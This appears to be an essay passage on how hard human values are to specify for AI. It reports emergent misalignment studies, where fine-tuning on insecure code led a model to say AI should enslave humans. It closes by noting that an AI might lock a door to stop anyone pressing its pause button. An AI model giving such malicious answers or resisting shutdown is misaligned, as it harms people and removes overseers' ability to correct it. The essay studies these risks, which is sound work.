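Experiments on language models give some evidence about how training changes an AI's apparent values. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

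Another model was trained on code with the same flaws, but in its training data the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model did not become malicious, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend also on what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions.

Later that year, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the cause inside a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. At each step, the model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, and adding a fixed list to those numbers shifts them in one "direction". The researchers found a direction that distinguished malicious answers from ordinary ones in a version of the model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that direction also suppressed most of the malicious answers in versions trained on different material, such as risky financial advice. The different training material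 had apparently changed the model in much the same way.

A direction in this model is a list of 5,120 numbers, which take up about 10 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The whole model takes up nearly 30 gigabytes. Given the model, the contrast between a decent assistant and a malicious one therefore has a fairly short description. This supports the view that a world-model can supply most of the information. It also explains how a few thousand examples of bad code could have such broad effects, since the model didn't have to learn what malice was from the code.

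But telling a helpful assistant from a villain is much easier than specifying human value. The direction doesn't show how much freedom is worth giving up for safety, or whether a future without boredom would be a loss. A pluralist and a hedonist would agree about nearly all the malicious answers, so the experiments don't favour either view. They also don't show that the original model cared about people, only that it behaved as if it did until further training changed it.

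Language model developers already rely on short descriptions written for a reader who knows a great deal. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains values and reasons in ordinary prose, with a few absolute prohibitions. It says that words such as "good" and "wise" have their usual meanings unless it specifies otherwise. The literal-minded reader in the complexity thesis could not use such a document. This approach depends on the model having learned those meanings from human writing, and on training that makes the model act on them.

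### What a learner would need on each view

One yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. If a value takes a million bits to describe to a particular learner, the learner needs at least a million such answers, or the same information in a richer form. The source of the complexity doesn't change this minimum, but it does change which kind of example helps.

If humans have many separate values, the learner needs examples in which those values favor different choices. In everyday life, people with more freedom are often happier, and people with more friends are often healthier. Suppose the option that gives people more freedom also makes them happier in 99 of every 100 examples. Then only the remaining one helps the learner find out whether people want freedom for its own sake. Cases such as the happy community with a secret manager are useful because they separate goods that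 usually occur together, but they are also strange, and people's answers to them may be unreliable.

If values are few but finely drawn, the learner needs cases near the boundaries. How many it needs depends on whether the boundaries are regular. Finding one threshold among 1,024 steps takes 10 well-chosen questions, because each answer can rule out half of the remaining steps. If the verdict varies irregularly from step to step, the learner has to ask about all 1,024. Learning a rule with irregular interactions between 30 factors would take more than a billion answers, however well the learner chose its questions.

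Value is easiest to specify if most of its complexity lies in beliefs and concepts, because a system that learns to predict human writing picks up many of those without labels. Its builders would still need some assurance that its concepts match ours in unfamiliar situations, where the training text gives little guidance.

Reflection creates a different difficulty, because human writing records what people say now, and the values they would have after much more thought may be different, perhaps simpler. A participant in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* pointed out that a better language model would more accurately predict what people would say, including people with somehow improved minds. Builders would still have to specify what counts as an improvement. People who expect reflection to leave only pleasure might disagree about that with people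 who expect it to preserve nearly everything.

### Which errors the right scale would prevent

If Q Home were right that most of the complexity lies in a favoured scale, builders would have much less to specify. A band of sizes and a band of durations take about 22 bits to specify, so a learner could find them from a few dozen well-chosen examples.

Getting the scale right would prevent some mistakes. An AI that cared only about things of roughly human size and speed would reject the universe of tiny, highly rewarded programs from Arbital's dialogue about worthwhile happiness. It would also refuse to restrain people for the benefit of bacteria, and it wouldn't treat prisoners as having freedom of movement just because the Earth carries them around the Sun.

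But the favoured scale doesn't rule out the next idea in the dialogue, a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, because the brain is the right size and its pleasure can last for decades. It also allows a lifetime spent among simulated friends. To reject these, the AI would need to know that people care about truth and about each other.

Even the case of the pink cars is only partly a matter of scale. A limit on a project's total size would stop an AI from filling galaxies with pink cars, but a preference for human-sized objects wouldn't, since each car is about the right size. Neither would stop the AI from painting a car pink when its owner likes it blue.

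Many of the standard examples of a misunderstood wish happen entirely at human scale. The broom floods a room with buckets of water, and the mother dies within seconds, a few metres from where she was standing. The malicious answers in the emergent misalignment experiments are also about people. An AI may only need to lock a door to stop anyone from pressing its pause button.
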